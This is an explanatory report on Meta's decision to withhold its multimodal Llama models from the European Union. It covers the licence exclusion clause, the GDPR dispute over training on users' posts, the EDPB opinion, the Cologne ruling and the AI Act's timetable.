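# Meta's 2024 decision to withhold multimodal Llama models from the European Union

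## What did Meta withhold, and from whom?

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops Llama, a family of AI models that others can download. On 17 July 2024 Meta announced that it planned to release the next major Llama model within months, but not in the European Union, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The model would be multimodal, meaning that it works with images and sound as well as text. *Meta stops EU roll-out of AI model due to regulatory concerns* (Kroet, 2024) reports that Meta gave this statement to the news site Axios and confirmed it to Euronews a day later.

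According to Axios' *Scoop*, Meta would withhold its next multimodal model and future ones from the EU. Customers and companies there would still get a larger, text-only version of Llama 3, and they received it the same month as part of Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Meta also planned to release the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU but kept a nearly identical data protection law, because it said it did not see the same uncertainty there. Some news reports called the decision a delay, but Meta's statement included no end date.

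### The models and the laws

A multimodal model can summarise a contract from a photograph, whereas a text-only model needs someone to paste in the words. It can also identify the best month from a sales chart. Meta wanted such models for smartphones and its Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have a camera and could, for example, translate a street sign for the wearer.

Llama models are also open-weight, which means that Meta offers their weights as files. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a developer sets by training a model. Anyone who has the files can run the model on their own computers, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) and build it into a product. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, users send each request to the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off a country by refusing its requests. Meta cannot do this once a model is on someone else's computer.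 To keep an open-weight model out of the EU, it has to restrict who can download the model and what the licence allows.

Meta's stated reason for giving Llama away is that openness "drives innovation and is good for developers, Meta, and the world", though the licence has limits, such as requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Meta earns its money from advertising and did not sell access to Llama, so free copies did not undercut its business. Outside developers who build on Llama also improve the tools around it and must display the words "Built with Llama". When Meta refused a licence to European developers, it therefore gave up some of their goodwill and their work on Llama, but hardly any sales.

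Two EU laws form the background. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use such data, and national data protection authorities can fine it and order it to stop. Ireland's authority takes the lead on Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin. The AI Act, which the EU published only days before Meta's statement, regulates AI systems and models themselves, with heavier duties where the risks are greater. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, starting with bans on a few practices in February 2025 and duties for developers of general-purpose models such as Llama in August 2025. So none of its duties bound Meta in July 2024, and the Act does not prohibit multimodal models, as the German technology site heise online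 pointed out in *Meta*.

Meta's statement named neither law, but the company told reporters that its difficulty was with the GDPR, according to AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024). Meta was then in a dispute with regulators over training its models on European users' posts. It had not used data from its users in the EU to train the text-only Llama models that stayed available there, according to a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators*.

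### The clause and the download block

Ten weeks after the statement, on 25 September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2 in four sizes. Two were text-only models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, and developers in the EU could download them. Meta withheld the other two, of 11 and 90 billion parameters, which were the first Llama models that could handle images.

The two models that arrived fell short of what Meta had described in July. Axios had written of models that reason across video, audio, images and text. According to Meta's documentation page, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, the released models take in text and still images, produce only text, and support only English for questions about images. Meta's launch article, *Llama 3.2* (2024), explains that its engineers started from the Llama 3.1 text models and trained an adapter, an additional component that feeds image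 information into them. They left the language model's own parameters unchanged during that training so that its text abilities would stay the same. This limited the European loss, because developers in the EU could already lawfully use Llama 3.1, a close equivalent of the language half, and lacked only the part for images.

A reader of Meta's launch article could easily have missed the exclusion. The article had one sentence on "multimodal availability in Europe", which only referred readers to the acceptable use policy.

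The exclusion depends on two documents. Section 1(a) of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants licensees a "worldwide" right to use, copy, modify and distribute the models. The agreement also incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy, which is mostly a list of forbidden uses, such as weapons development, fraud and spam. After that list, the EU exclusion clause withholds the Section 1(a) rights to multimodal models from "an individual domiciled in, or a company with a principal place of business in" the EU. The restriction "does not apply to end users of a product or service" that includes such a model.

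So whether the clause applies depends on where a person lives or where a company has its main place of business, regardless of where the computer running the model is.

The exclusion clause covers only the EU, which is a little odd because the licence otherwise groups the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) with Switzerland. Licensees in all these countries contract with Meta's Irish subsidiary. A company in Oslo keeps its licence for the multimodal models, although Norway applies the GDPR just as EU members do. Meta gives no reason for the exclusion in either document. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to that silence in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and argued that a licence with such restrictions does not deserve Meta's label "open source". But it overstated the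 exclusion by describing the newer licences as shutting any person in the EU out of the model, when the text-only models remained open to Europeans and end users were exempt.

Meta backed the clause with a technical barrier on Hugging Face, the website where many developers download open-weight models. When Llama 3.2 came out, the blogger Nils Durner recorded the notice in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*: "Downloads of this model are not accessible from the European Union". Such a barrier takes very little effort to set up. A test page by CharlieBoyer, a Hugging Face employee, consists of a Llama 4 licence tag and a one-line setting that disallows access from the EU.

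Judging by the wording of the notice, the barrier depends on where someone is when they try to download, which is not the test the licence uses. A Spanish student on holiday in New York could download the files but would still have no licence. An engineer in the Paris office of an American firm could not download them, even though her employer holds a licence. The barrier also doesn't block copies of the files that licensees elsewhere have put online. A Berlin company that obtains such a copy can run it but has no right to do so.

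### From Llama 3.2 to Llama 4

Meta kept the clause in its next two releases and changed only the version number. The clause had no effect in Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, because that 70-billion-parameter model handles only text. It still caused some confusion. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the Hugging Face user ptrdvn asked for confirmation that the restriction did not apply to a text-only model, and Meta's Llama team confirmed it.

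On 5 April 2025 Meta released two multimodal Llama 4 models, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes how Meta trained each as a single network on text, images and video from the start, instead of attaching an image component to a finished text model as it had before. Meta released no text-only version, so the clause in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), though unchanged, now covered everything released that day. A developer in Lisbon had no licence to use Scout even for sorting e-mails, because the clause excludes people from a model regardless of how they plan to use it.

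The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* describes the exclusion as a new limitation in the Llama licence. The wording was already six months old, but its scope was new, and so was Meta's stated reason, which the article gives as "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act. Meta has since released at least one newer multimodal model, Muse Glimmer, without a territorial exclusion, under the standard open-source licence Apache 2.0 in August 2026.

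### Who may do what

Meta explains the clause in its developer FAQ, *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. In the August 2026 version, the same answers cover Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4.

A start-up based in Berlin, for example, has no licence for the image models of Llama 3.2 or for anything in Llama 4, because its principal place of business is in the EU. It may not run them on its own servers, fine-tune them on its customers' invoices or put them into an app, even one that it sells only in America. It may use Llama 3.3 and the other text-only models. It may also ask Meta for an exception. Meta considers requests for otherwise prohibited uses case by case, but the FAQ contains no criteria for these decisions.

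An American software firm that competes with the Berlin start-up is allowed to build a product on Llama 4 and sell it in the EU in line with its "standard global distribution business practices". Its European customers are allowed to use that product. The start-up could be one of those customers, even though it is not allowed to build such a product itself.

If the American firm has an office in Paris, an engineer there may work with the models, because her employer's licence covers the work she does for it. Meta confirms this both for employees who live in the EU and for whole development teams in an EU office. If she wants to use Llama 4 for a project of her own, she counts as an individual domiciled in the EU and has no licence. She may still use any app that contains the model as an end user.

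A German manufacturer's subsidiary in Ohio may use the models, since it is a company outside the EU and its German ownership makes no difference. But Meta bars EU-based affiliates from any involvement in development or distribution. If the group's AI specialists are in Munich, they cannot help the subsidiary, even though specialists in an American company's Munich office may build with the same model.

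Consumers in the EU don't need a licence to use any product that contains a multimodal Llama model, as long as the company offering it has the right to build such products.

These answers leave at least one common arrangement unsettled. Many developers rent access to a model from a cloud provider, pay per request and build their own app on top, without ever downloading the model. A European developer who rents Llama 4 from an American provider might count as an end user of the provider's service. But he also builds and distributes a product based on the model, which the clause does not allow EU companies to do. The licence does not define "end user" in a way that settles the question, and a cautious lawyer would probably tell him to ask Meta first.

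### A narrower exclusion than the announcement suggested

Meta's September 2024 licence lets companies outside the EU sell products there that use the new models, and lets people in the EU use those products. Axios had reported in July that Meta's decision to withhold the models could also prevent such sales. That would have denied European consumers every service built on the models and given foreign firms a strong reason to choose another model. Meta needs no licence for its own products and decides for each one whether to launch it in Europe.

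The burden fell on European developers, including researchers and hobbyists as well as companies. The clause prevents Meta from granting the models directly to people or companies in the EU, but it does not keep the models' effects out of the EU. A Llama model that describes photographs for a French user does the same thing with the same data whether a French or a Californian firm built the app. This fits a company more concerned about its own legal exposure as a supplier than about what the models might do to Europeans, although the wording alone cannot prove a motive.

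Fer, who wanted to enter the KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining contest, tried to obtain the Llama 3.2 models it required and saw a notice that the multimodal ones were not available in Fer's region. In *Question about llama models and restrictions*, Fer asked the organisers whether participants in Europe could compete at all. Balint Molnar-Kalo, a solutions architect, appealed to Meta in a public Hugging Face post, *Request for Compliance with EU Regulations*. Molnar-Kalo argued that vision models do not in themselves conflict with EU rules and asked the company to work with regulators to resolve any obstacles.

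## Which rules was Meta worried about, and what did it predict?

Meta's dispute with European privacy regulators was about a plan to train AI models on what people post on Facebook and Instagram.

### The dispute over training data

Meta planned to train the models behind its AI features on public posts, photos and photo captions from people in the EU and the UK, but not on private messages between friends and family. It told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) about the plan in March 2024, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Meta told users in May, through notices and its *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*.

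Meta chose legitimate interest over consent as its legal ground for using personal data. Both are among the six grounds the GDPR allows. Consent requires a company to ask people first and leave out the data of anyone who doesn't answer. A company that relies on legitimate interest doesn't have to ask, but it must have a real interest in using the data, need the data for that purpose, and be able to show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its interest. People may object, but the company can use the data of those who don't respond. Since most users never open a privacy form, the choice between these grounds largely determines how much data a company gets.

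Fratta (2024), who worked on privacy policy at Meta, made the company's case in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*. Since 22 May, Meta had sent people in Europe more than two billion notifications and emails linking to an objection form that took three clicks to reach. If someone objected before training began, Meta would exclude their data from the current round and all later ones. It would not train on the accounts of Europeans under 18.

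On 6 June noyb (2024), an Austrian privacy organisation chaired by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints with authorities in 11 countries. It asked them to use an urgency procedure, which lets an authority provisionally halt a use of data, because Meta's new privacy policy was to take effect on 26 June. It argued that the GDPR required opt-in consent. The EU's Court of Justice, it said, had already rejected legitimate interest as Meta's ground for using personal data in advertising, and "AI technology" was a vaguer purpose. It objected that about 400 million Europeans would have to act to protect themselves, using a form that noyb found hard to reach and that asked them to give personal reasons. It also argued that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest for sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religious belief, which Meta had earlier said it could not separate from other data.

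The advertising judgment did not settle the matter, because the balance between a company's interest and its users' rights depends on what the company does with the data. noyb also read the privacy policy as broadly as possible, to cover non-public data collected since 2007, whereas Meta and the DPC described a plan limited to public content from adults. noyb's point about permanence was harder to answer. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) likewise warned users that nobody can simply reverse the training of a large language model on personal data.

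Meta met the Data Protection Commission (DPC) on 13 June and announced a pause the next day. It said it was responding to a request from the DPC on behalf of Europe's regulators. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the DPC welcomed a "decision by Meta" that had followed "intensive engagement". Axios wrote that Meta was "ordered" to pause, but neither side's statement mentions an order. A couple of weeks later, Meta received dozens of questions from privacy regulators across the region. According to the Hamburg regulator, Europe's authorities were still clarifying at the end of June whether Meta could rely on legitimate interest or needed consent.

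Meta complained mainly about the timing. It told Axios that it had briefed regulators months ahead and had addressed the minimal feedback it received. Even noyb partly backs this up. On the day of the pause, noyb (2024) wrote that the DPC had first approved the plan and then reversed its position under pressure from other regulators. The DPC's later account mentions no approval, only problems that it found and passed on to Meta. In either case, Meta had to stop 12 days before its policy was due to take effect, so it had some reason to call the regulators unpredictable.

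Meta also objected that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. That may show uneven enforcement, but it doesn't show that the training was lawful.

### What the AI Act required of open models

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the four basic duties of a company that puts such a model on the EU market:

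- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the company trained and tested it, for the authorities to request;
- give information about the model's abilities and limits to firms that build it into their products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

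Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their developers also don't need a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, modify and distribute the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

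It was unclear in 2024 whether Llama would qualify as open-source under the EU AI Act. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) noted that the Act did not define "open-source", which left the Commission some room to interpret the term. By 2026, The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that licences with user thresholds do not qualify, and Llama's licence has one.

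The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable ones. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Developers of these models must meet all four duties whatever the licence. They must also test the models for dangerous weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Article 101* page.

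This is a modest amount of paperwork for most open models, but a company already in a dispute over its training data might not want to publish a summary of that data.

### GDPR or AI Act?

Axios had reported that Meta's problem was the GDPR, not the AI Act, but many readers thought otherwise. Techzine's *Why Meta will keep its multimodal AI models out of Europe* attributed the decision to the AI Act, and Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* discussed it alongside the Act's new compliance deadlines. The technology blogger Gruber (2024) sarcastically called it a win for Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager, the EU commissioners for the internal market and for competition, neither of whom enforced privacy law. heise online described the cause as unclear and added a third possibility, the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Apple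 had blamed that law in June for withholding its own AI features.

The AI Act's timetable makes the Act a less likely reason for Meta's decision. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers only in August 2026, a year after their duties began, and models on the market before those duties began have until August 2027 to comply. If Meta had released a multimodal model in the EU in autumn 2024, it would have had almost three years to comply.

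The AI Act also sets its threshold for systemic risk by the amount of computation used in training, whether or not a model handles images. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model trains on. Meta says it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. At 15 trillion, the text-only Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold, and Meta released it in the EU in July, the same month as its statement about withholding multimodal models. The larger of the two image models that Meta later withheld, with 90 billion parameters, comes to about 0.8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The estimate is rough, and Meta's July statement gave no size for the planned model. Still, if Meta had mainly been worried about the AI Act, it probably would not have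 withheld the image model while releasing a text model that carried heavier duties.

Two facts fit the GDPR explanation less well. The first is that Meta planned to release the model in the UK. Meta attributed this to clearer regulators there, but the UK also has no AI Act, so the plan would fit a worry about that Act too. Meta had also agreed to pause its training plans in the UK at the privacy regulator's request, according to the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). Those plans were therefore on hold in both the UK and the EU when Meta promised the model to the UK but not the EU. The second fact is that the later exclusion clause doesn't cover Norway, where noyb had filed one of its complaints but the AI Act had not yet been adopted.

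On balance, the GDPR better explains the July 2024 decision, because Meta named it at the time and was in a dispute over it. The AI Act may have been a secondary worry, and by the release of Llama 4, Meta was giving it as the reason.

### Why images and not text

The most plausible reason Meta treated the two kinds of model differently is their training data. The dispute did not involve its text models, because Meta had kept European users' data out of them. Meta said it had trained Llama 3 without data from any of its users. For a multimodal model, Meta's most valuable material is probably the public photos and captions in the disputed plan, since models learn to interpret images from pictures paired with descriptions.

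Photos are also harder to sort by country. A picture that an American tourist posts from Rome shows Italians who never received a notice, some of whom may have no account. noyb reported that Meta had said it could not technically separate its European users' data from everyone else's.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the models Meta withheld. Llama 3.2's image models were trained on 6 billion image-text pairs, but NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 90b vision instruct* page gives the data collection method as "Unknown". The evidence for Llama 4 is better. The Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Meta's documentation, which lists publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts among the sources.

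However, this explanation is incomplete, because keeping a finished model out of Europe would not undo any breach Meta had committed by training it on Europeans' data. Withholding the model could still reduce the damage, because each distribution of the weights might be a further breach if the model itself contained personal data. Whether models trained on personal data do contain it was an open question in 2024.

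Meta also said it wanted European data to improve quality. Fratta wrote that without local information, Meta could offer people only a "second-rate experience". This may explain why Meta held back its AI assistant, but it is a poor reason for withholding downloadable weights, since European developers could have added local data themselves, and Meta was willing to give them text models without it.

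### The forecast in four claims

Meta did not publish a prediction. Its decision makes most sense, though, if the company expected certain things, and one can treat those expectations as an implicit forecast and check them:

1. EU privacy regulators would not soon say what training the law allows. A Meta representative told Axios that they take much longer than regulators elsewhere to interpret existing law. Since Meta planned its release within months, "soon" should mean roughly the end of 2024.
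2. Releasing an open multimodal model in the EU was too risky for any developer. If rivals released such models there without legal trouble, that would count against this claim.
3. The same would hold for later models. Meta's decision covered future multimodal models too, with no end date.
4. The AI Act would burden open models. Commentators added this claim in 2024. Meta came close to it a year later, when it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, who complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers".

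The claim about every developer is the least certain to reflect Meta's view. It is based on Meta's statement, in which the company blamed the "European regulatory environment", a condition all developers share. But ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that Meta had not said exactly what its concerns were, and they may have been specific to a company with Meta's data and record with regulators.

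### How likely did Meta think a penalty was?

*Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, a newsletter article, interpreted the decision as a way for Meta to avoid being charged, banned or fined. Meta could have wanted to avoid these outcomes even if it thought they were unlikely. (The article also mistakenly reported that 11 national authorities had objected to Meta's plan, when 11 had received complaints.)

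Let p be the chance that a release leads to a penalty, L the size of the penalty, C the cost of complying with the rules and B the benefit of the release to the company. Withholding pays if

p × L + C > B

which is the same as p > (B − C) / L.

Article 83 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, allows fines for using personal data without a valid legal ground of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2023 was about $135 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $5.4 billion. As an illustration, suppose that any fine would be the maximum, that compliance costs nothing, and that an EU release of the model is worth $50 million to Meta, a low figure because Meta licenses Llama free of charge. Meta would then do better to withhold the model if it thought the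 chance of a fine was above 50 / 5,400, or about 0.9%. Even a 2% chance would be enough.

The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty, L. Regulators must weigh the gravity of a breach, whether it was intentional, the company's earlier infringements and how far it cooperated, so the maximum fine is far from automatic. noyb mentions an earlier €395 million fine on Meta. With a penalty of $400 million, the threshold probability of a fine rises to 12.5%, which is not negligible but still well short of "likely". Compliance costs lower the threshold, and if they exceed $50 million, withholding is more profitable even without any risk of a fine.

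In the formula, p should include only the additional risk of a fine from releasing the model in the EU, because Meta could face a fine for the training whether or not it released the model there. That makes p smaller. But a company can release a withheld model later, whereas it can't take back published weights, which is a reason to wait even when the numbers are close.

A smaller developer with a turnover of €200 million faces a maximum fine of €20 million, because 4% of its turnover is less than that. If an EU release is worth €50 million to that firm, even a certain fine would not justify withholding the model. Meta could therefore withhold a model while a European start-up released one under the same law and regulators, without either misjudging the risk, so Meta's refusal is weak evidence that release was too risky for every developer.

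### Withholding as pressure

Some observers doubted that legal risk was Meta's only reason. Axios' *Tech giants up ante by withholding products from EU* described withholding products as one of the strongest tools American technology companies had against regulation they disliked. In June, Schrems had said that Meta's announcement of the pause read a bit like "collective punishment", with a whole continent losing a product because one European insists on his rights. noyb argued that Meta could launch its AI in Europe at any time if it asked users for consent. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) also wondered whether "more strategic reasons" lay behind such delays.

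A fair amount of evidence supports this reading. Meta announced the decision more than two months before it had a model to withhold, while regulators were still considering its answers, and it blamed Europe's regulatory environment in general terms. Fratta had ended the article by asking whether Europe wanted to watch while the rest of the world benefited from AI. Meta also gave up little by making the threat. Such refusals can be short-lived. OpenAI kept a new voice feature for ChatGPT out of the EU in early October 2024, reportedly because of the AI Act, but announced its release there on 22 October, although the Act had not changed.

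But Meta carried out the threat quietly. It gave the exclusion one sentence at the launch of Llama 3.2, and would probably have said more if it had wanted to stir up European developers against their regulators. There were also precedents that look like ordinary legal delay. AFP recalled that Meta had held back its social network Threads in the EU for several months, and that Google had also held back its AI tools there. In the same week as the EU announcement, Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil, where the data protection authority had struck down part of the company's privacy policy. Meta could have been pressuring both governments, or its legal department could have been reacting to the same kind of problem in both places.

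Meta could have acted on both motives at once. If G is the value of the concessions that Meta hoped to gain by withholding, the condition becomes p × L + C + G > B. In the example above, a G of more than $50 million would satisfy the condition by itself, even if Meta saw no risk of a fine. Meta's later conduct is better evidence of its motives than the refusal. If Meta was only waiting for guidance on training data, it would drop the exclusion once it had that guidance, but it would have a reason to keep the exclusion if it was pressing for lighter AI rules in general.

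## How did European authorities respond, and did the rules become clearer?

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier declined to comment on an individual company's decision, according to Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty*. He added that companies are responsible for making their services comply with EU law, and that all companies that do so are welcome in Europe. The DPC did not immediately answer Axios' request for comment. Margrethe Vestager's remark about a "stunning, open declaration" by a company that wanted to disable competition referred to Apple, which had held back its own AI features a month before Meta's decision.

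Regnier's answer did not deal with Meta's complaint, which was that regulators would not tell it what compliance required.

### The campaign for "regulatory certainty"

Meta took that complaint to the public in August 2024, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Daniel Ek, the head of Spotify, published an article in *The Economist* in favour of open-source AI in Europe. They argued that regulators had told Meta to delay its training because the regulators could not agree among themselves, not because Meta had broken any law. They gave the missing multimodal Llama as an example of what Europe would lose.

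An open letter followed on 19 September, six days before Meta released Llama 3.2. The signatories called for quick and consistent decisions under EU data law that would let companies train AI on European data. They included Zuckerberg, Ek, the heads of Ericsson, SAP, Klarna and thyssenkrupp, and AI researchers. Some had a direct interest, such as EssilorLuxottica, which makes the Ray-Ban smart glasses with Meta.

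The signatories wanted favourable rules as well as clear ones. A quick, consistent decision that Meta needed everyone's consent would have given companies certainty but would not have satisfied the signatories. Privacy campaigners thought the law was already clear enough. Max Schrems of noyb still relied on the advertising judgment in 2025, when he asked how Meta could have a legitimate interest to "suck up all data for AI training", as The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025) reports.

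Meta was right on the narrower point that regulators did not agree. On 4 September, two weeks before the letter, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion, noting that Europe's national privacy authorities had no harmonised position on AI models. The EDPB is the body in which those authorities agree on a common reading of the GDPR.

### The Board's opinion of December 2024

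The EDPB had at most 14 weeks to adopt its opinion once the file was complete, and it did so on 17 December 2024, five months after Meta's statement. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) deals with AI models in general, and the Board did not rule on Meta's plan.

The Board's main answer was that a company can rely on legitimate interest to train a model if it passes the usual three-step test. The Board gave developing a conversational assistant as an example of an interest that can pass the first step. A company fails the second step if it could reach the same goal less intrusively or with less data. The third step weighs the company's interest against people's rights, and much depends on whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data, for instance because they knew they had made it public.

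A company that would fail the third step can still pass if it adds safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires.

The DPC had also asked whether a finished model contains personal data. Hamburg's privacy authority had argued, in a discussion paper published the day before Meta's July statement, that large language models do not contain personal data. The EDPB disagreed that this holds for all models. It said a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data, through an attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant, and that authorities have to assess this case by case.

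This matters more for open-weight models, which other companies run, than for closed ones. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, any company that deploys it should first check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. A European firm using such a model would therefore take on some of the developer's legal problem. If the model is anonymous, the breach in training does not affect its later use.

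Companies now knew that legitimate interest was a possible legal basis and which questions a regulator would ask, but not which answers would be good enough. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the lawyers Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues welcomed the confirmation of legitimate interest but thought the Board had moved only part of the way from theory to practical solutions.

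### What the DPC accepted in May 2025

Meta revised its plan after the opinion. On 14 April 2025, it announced that it would resume the work it had paused, using adults' public posts and comments, according to Fortune's *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025). It would also use people's exchanges with its AI assistant. Training was to start on 27 May.

The Data Protection Commission published its position on 21 May, ten months after Meta's July statement. It had reviewed the new plan, collected comments from the other European authorities and made recommendations, and Meta had adopted a series of changes:

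- a simpler objection form, which worked inside the apps and in every European country and stayed open for more than a year;
- a longer notice period, and information on how to switch all published posts to private;
- removal of identifying details, filtering of the training data, and filters on what the model can produce;
- updated risk assessments and a new written case for relying on legitimate interest.

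The DPC also required a report from Meta, due in October 2025, on how well these safeguards worked.

The DPC did not declare the training lawful, though many people took the statement as approval. It described what Meta had improved, called parts of the law's application to AI "complex" and kept its powers to act later. The statement shows companies which safeguards persuaded the lead regulator not to intervene, but it gives them no protection if the regulator changes its mind.

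### The Cologne ruling

Two days later, on 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne went further and rejected an application for an injunction to stop the training before it began. The applicant was Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association.

The court applied the same three steps as the EDPB. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate economic interest in developing generative AI. It also accepted that Meta needed the data, because Meta had looked at alternatives such as synthetic data and made a credible case that they would not work as well (Taylor Wessing, 2025). In the balancing step, the court gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and that users had six weeks to object through a form that an average person could manage. It also found that users could expect this use of anything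 they posted after 26 June 2024, because Meta had told them about it by then. This last argument does not cover older posts, which Meta also planned to use.

Sensitive data, such as information on health or religion, was harder to justify using, because the GDPR has a stricter rule for it and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. According to Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), the court held that information people post publicly about themselves falls under the exception for data a person has made public. For information posted by someone else, the court drew on the Court of Justice's 2014 judgment on Google's search results. It held that because the training is not aimed at any particular person, the stricter rule does not apply until the person the data describes asks Meta to remove it.

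The association had also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which bars large platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The court held that "combining" means linking the same user's data across services, whereas Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one unsorted collection.

The law firm Freshfields welcomed the ruling for providing much-needed legal certainty. Pesch (2025), a professor of data protection law, strongly disagreed in *AI hot mess*, objecting that the court had in effect allowed the use of sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest, which the GDPR does not provide for. She added that people who appear in other users' posts have no way to object, even if they have never had an account. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's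 *Cologne ruling*.

Pesch's objection about sensitive data is serious, because the court's exception for other people's posts has no clear basis in the text of the GDPR.

Her account of the hearing suggests that the rules were still hard to predict. According to the two attendees she relied on, one of whom worked for the consumer association, the judges said on 22 May that Meta's plan clearly violated the Digital Markets Act, but ruled the opposite the next day. Meta wanted that result, but its lawyers could hardly have foreseen it on the evening of the hearing. Hamburg's privacy commissioner gave up his earlier view that language models contain no personal data and announced an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany. He dropped the procedure five days later for the sake of a consistent European position.

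### Training begins, and the challenges continue

Meta started training on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than first planned. The data included public photos, videos and captions from all past years, according to the Hamburg data protection authority (2025), so it covered the kind of material a multimodal model needs.

None of the legal challenges since then has stopped the training. The Cologne ruling is final, as the law firm Loschelder (2025) notes, but it came from urgent proceedings, in which judges examine a case only briefly. In August 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a later challenge by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. The court therefore did not decide whether the training was lawful.

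noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May 2025 and threatened an EU-wide injunction. Schrems also raised the possibility of a class action, in which 400 million users might each claim €500. That would come to €200 billion, more than Meta's yearly revenue at the time. Meta replied that noyb was "wrong on the facts and the law", according to Brussels Signal (2025). In November 2026, noyb still listed the injunction as "planned", without a court or a filing date.

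noyb's complaints of June 2024 have not gone well either. The DPC decided one of them on 16 March 2026, 20 months after Meta's statement, and noyb records the case as lost. noyb's *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* shows that the DPC sent a preliminary draft in another, brought with the Norwegian Consumer Council, the day before it published its statement on Meta. A third, which went through the Spanish authority, was still pending in late 2025.

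Pesch's sources had expected the DPC to open proceedings against Meta from October 2025. The DPC opened three new inquiries that year, none of them into Meta, according to *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025* (McGinley, Brennan and colleagues, 2026). One concerned the social network X, which had used its European users' posts to train the Grok models. Meta and LinkedIn had discussed their plans with the DPC and improved their safeguards. The law firm Arthur Cox describes the regulator's engagement with Meta as ongoing.

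By mid-2025, a large platform had a fairly clear process to follow: consult the DPC, notify users, offer an easy way to object, and document everything. Meta lost almost a year and could not use the data of anyone who objected. A small developer that collects its data from the open web would find this process harder to follow because it has no means of notifying the people concerned.

In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's privacy authority had imposed on OpenAI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

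### The AI Act becomes more specific

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, twelve and a half months after Meta's statement. The Commission explained these duties only weeks earlier, in a Code of Practice published on 10 July and guidelines published on 18 July. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May for the code.

The guidelines made clear that Llama does not count as open source. They rule out licences with user thresholds, as The Next Web also reports, and Llama's licence has one. Meta therefore has to supply the full technical documentation, though it could still change this by choosing a standard open-source licence.

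The guidelines were lighter for companies that build on such models. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that the original training took. Few European start-ups use close to that much.

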